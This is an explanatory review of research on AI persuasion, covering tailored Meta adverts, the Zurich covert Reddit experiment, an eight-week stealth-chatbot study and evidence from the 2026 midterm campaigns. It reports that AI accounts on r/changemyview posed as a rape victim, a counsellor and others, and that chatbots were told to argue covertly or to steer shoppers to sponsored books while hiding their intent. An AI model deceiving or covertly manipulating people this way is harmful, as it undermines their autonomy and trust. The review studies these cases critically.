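| Group | No text | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
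|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

El Fraihi and colleagues conclude that personalisation did not significantly improve engagement. But their statistical model compares each strategy with the advert that had no text, and the estimates they treat as averages apply only to young men. A simple average over the four groups gives engagement of 22.1% for the personalised adverts and 20.5% for the generic ones, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The rough interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 3.4, so tailoring may have done nothing or raised engagement by as much as a sixth.

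The picture alone averaged 21%, about the same as the picture with generic text. Many people probably reacted to the picture and hardly read the text, which would limit how much tailoring the text could help.

Among older people, the linguistic advert did 5 points worse than the generic one (rough interval 1 to 9 points). Readers may not like an advert that opens with their age.

Each interaction cost between 10 and 17 cents, with an average of about 13 cents for the personalised adverts and 13.5 for the generic ones. The team also used Meta's "win rate", a simulated estimate of how likely each version is to have the lowest cost, and concluded that the platform favours personalised adverts even when users don't engage with them more. The clearest case doesn't support this, because young adults engaged more often with the linguistic advert than with the generic one. The linguistic advert had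 a win rate of 88% for this group and cost 10 cents per interaction, compared with 13 for the generic advert.

The team then showed the adverts to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic advert as the most appealing and the one they would be most likely to engage with. On Meta's platforms, however, the generic advert had the lowest engagement of all five versions among women and young adults. Survey participants read four adverts side by side, which hardly anyone does while scrolling, so their preferences may be genuine but predict little about their behaviour online.

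### How the platform chooses the audience

Advertisers on Meta don't fully control who sees their adverts. The platform's delivery system chooses among eligible users partly by predicting who will engage, and an advert's wording affects that prediction.

This can distort a comparison between two adverts even when Meta splits the audience fairly between them. Suppose that half of each audience are keen walkers, who engage with any advert for the GR20 30% of the time, and that everyone else engages 10% of the time. The delivery system shows the generic advert equally to walkers and non-walkers, so 20% of the people it reaches engage. Something in the tailored advert leads the system to show it more often to walkers. They make up 70% of the people it reaches, so 24% engage. The tailored advert seems better by 4 percentage points, although everyone would have responded the same way to either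 advert. If the system had shown the tailored advert mostly to non-walkers, the same error could have hidden a real benefit.

El Fraihi and colleagues tested how much an advert's wording can change who sees it. They ran the adverts again with no restrictions on age or gender and recorded who Meta showed them to. Men made up 63% of the people who saw the picture without text, but 54% of those who saw the linguistic advert for women. The contextual advert for young adults raised the share of people aged 18 to 24 from 41% to 49%. The linguistic and conceptual adverts written for older people had the opposite effect, reducing their share from 14% to 8%.

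In the engagement tests, the platform couldn't show an advert for women to men, but it could choose different women for each version. The 1.6-point difference therefore reflects both the appeal of the wording and the choice of audience. To separate the two, the platform would have to choose the recipient first and then pick the wording at random. Advertisers may not care about the distinction, since they pay for the combined effect.

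Even a clean result would have measured attention more than persuasion, because a like doesn't show that someone read the article or was persuaded to walk across Corsica.

### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum bans AI-generated comments, so posters expect the arguments to come from people.

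Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-generated replies there. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the method and analyse the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released:

| Type of reply | Models | Basis for tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | None |
| Personalised | The same three | The poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics |
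| Community-styled | GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas | The style of successful replies in the forum |

Other language models inferred the personal attributes from each poster's past posts. Nobody asked the posters whether these guesses were right, so some personalised replies may have been tailored to attributes the poster didn't have. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, a model compared them, and the winner was posted after a random delay.

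The AI accounts won deltas, with published totals of 6 to 12 per account. But the released comments aren't labelled by type, so other researchers can't use them to check whether the personalised replies did better than the generic ones.

Labels wouldn't solve every problem, because the accounts also lied about who they were. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. A reply could therefore have won a delta because of an invented life story instead of its argument or its fit to the reader. They also found that 46% of comments referred to an identity such as race, age or religion, but this doesn't measure personalisation, because a passing mention of teenagers counted no matter whom the comment addressed.

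### Why moderators and ethicists objected

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators said they often help researchers who ask first, but that these researchers had manipulated members without permission.

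Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that deceiving people without consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research laboratory on online communities at Cornell University, worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect that the other side is a bot. The moderators also thought the experiment was unnecessary. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

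The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Disclosure probably would have changed how people responded, but participants in the conspiracy dialogues knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their minds, so persuasion by AI doesn't always have to be studied in secret.

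The university formally warned the principal investigator but at first declined to block publication because it judged the findings valuable and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer then said the company was considering legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). According to a university statement in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the researchers themselves decided not to publish. They withdrew a draft they had already shared.

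### Eight weeks of covert arguments

An experiment can hide a persuader's purpose from people who have at least agreed to take part in a study. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups:

| Group | What happened over eight weeks | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
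|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | A custom chatbot argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| Open persuasion | An ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |
| Comparison | An ordinary chatbot | – | – |

One open conversation had roughly ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. If the groups were equal in size, the estimated covert effect of 0.034 would have a 95% margin of error between about 0.05 and 0.09, depending on how well people's earlier answers predicted their later ones. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, but it is unlikely to be much above 0.1.

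Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The argument depends on exposure, meaning whether people meet the persuasive message at all. In simplified form:

average effect on everyone = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed

Nearly everyone in an arranged conversation is exposed to the arguments. With the covert chatbot, exposure depended on whether people brought up one economic policy while using it for other things. If the covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation, an effect of 0.034 would mean they reached only about 9% of participants. If they reached half, the effect on those people would have been about 0.07, and exposure would explain much less of the gap.

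The two treatments also differed in focus and timing. The open conversation concentrated on the policy, whereas a covert argument had to fit into a conversation about something else and was probably shorter. The open conversation also came at the end, while the effects of covert arguments from the early weeks had more time to fade, as happened with arranged political conversations. An experiment could isolate the effect of exposure by having the covert chatbot bring up the policy on its own initiative for a random half of its users.

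The experiment didn't compare tailored arguments with generic ones, so it doesn't show whether tailoring would have worked better. An everyday chatbot may learn far more about someone in eight weeks than any profile in the earlier experiments contained, so it would be a good place to test tailoring. But the effect could be too small to measure. If personal data made covert arguments 5% more persuasive, as it did in the arranged political conversations, the gain would be about 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting that would take roughly two million people per group, even after adjusting for participants' earlier answers.

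### The case that attention is the obstacle

Many researchers think that the persuasive effects found in the laboratory are real, but that few people will ever give a political chatbot as much attention as participants do in an experiment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that conversations with Claude models were about as persuasive as campaign videos and adverts in two survey experiments with 10,417 people. Using simulations that included the cost of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But campaigns could reach many more people with the ordinary methods,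 because buying more advertising is far easier than getting more voters to chat.

Models have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. If field effects are still small, weak arguments are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

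Some field evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that had a chatbot text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10% to 20% of those voters stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If every voter who replied moved 10 points out of 100, a typical laboratory effect, the average effect across everyone the campaign texted would be 0.17 points.

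Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did worse than the polls predicted. But polls can be wrong for reasons unrelated to adverts, and the adverts could have gained the Republicans a point in an election that was going badly anyway. An AI-generated advert is also quite different from a conversation that answers a voter's own objections.

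He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. This suggests that being able to produce text easily isn't enough to attract an audience. However, the report covered only operations that OpenAI had caught, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to catch.

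### The case that effective uses are untried or unnoticed

The effects so far may also be small because persuaders have barely started using AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were still experimenting with AI text conversations in the last days before the midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used them even though he was against AI, and called this probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, but only some of them try to change voters' minds. A 1.7% reply rate in a first attempt is weak evidence of what campaigns could achieve after several elections of practice.

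People also start conversations with chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, including to talk about politics. A company that controlled such a chatbot could try to persuade its users without having to buy their attention. Kalla's experiment tested almost exactly this situation and found little effect, which is the best evidence against this worry. But it covered only one economic policy, and people may ask chatbots about their own decisions, such as whom to vote for or what to buy, much more often than about economic policy.

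Persuasion can have very different results when it concerns what the user came to discuss, as in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book with a chatbot's help. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards sponsored products, 61.2% picked one, substantially more than when the sponsored products merely appeared among the options. Only 17.9% noticed the steering, and this fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. Most people probably care less about which book they get than about economic policy, so the result may not carry over to politics.

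The Reddit experiment is further evidence that persuasion can go unnoticed. The accounts posted for about four months in a forum where people examine arguments closely, and Reddit told 404 Media that it hadn't known about the experiment. Outsiders looking for AI persuasion there in early 2025 might have concluded there was none. But going unnoticed isn't evidence that the persuasion worked, and the deltas don't show whether any change of opinion lasted a month.

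The two explanations are compatible, since attention could be the main obstacle now and persuaders could still find ways around it. A campaign could test this by having its chatbot text a random selection of voters and later surveying everyone, including those who never replied to the texts. The survey should come from an organisation with no visible link to the campaign, so that the texts don't affect who answers it.

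Campaigns could also test whether tailoring helps get attention, which experiments with a captive audience can't measure. They could randomly send voters either a generic opening text or one that mentions a local concern, then count the replies. If the generic text had a reply rate of 1.7%, detecting an increase to 2% would take about 32,000 voters per group. That small increase would still raise the number of people who hear the arguments by 18%, which could matter more than making the arguments 5% more persuasive.
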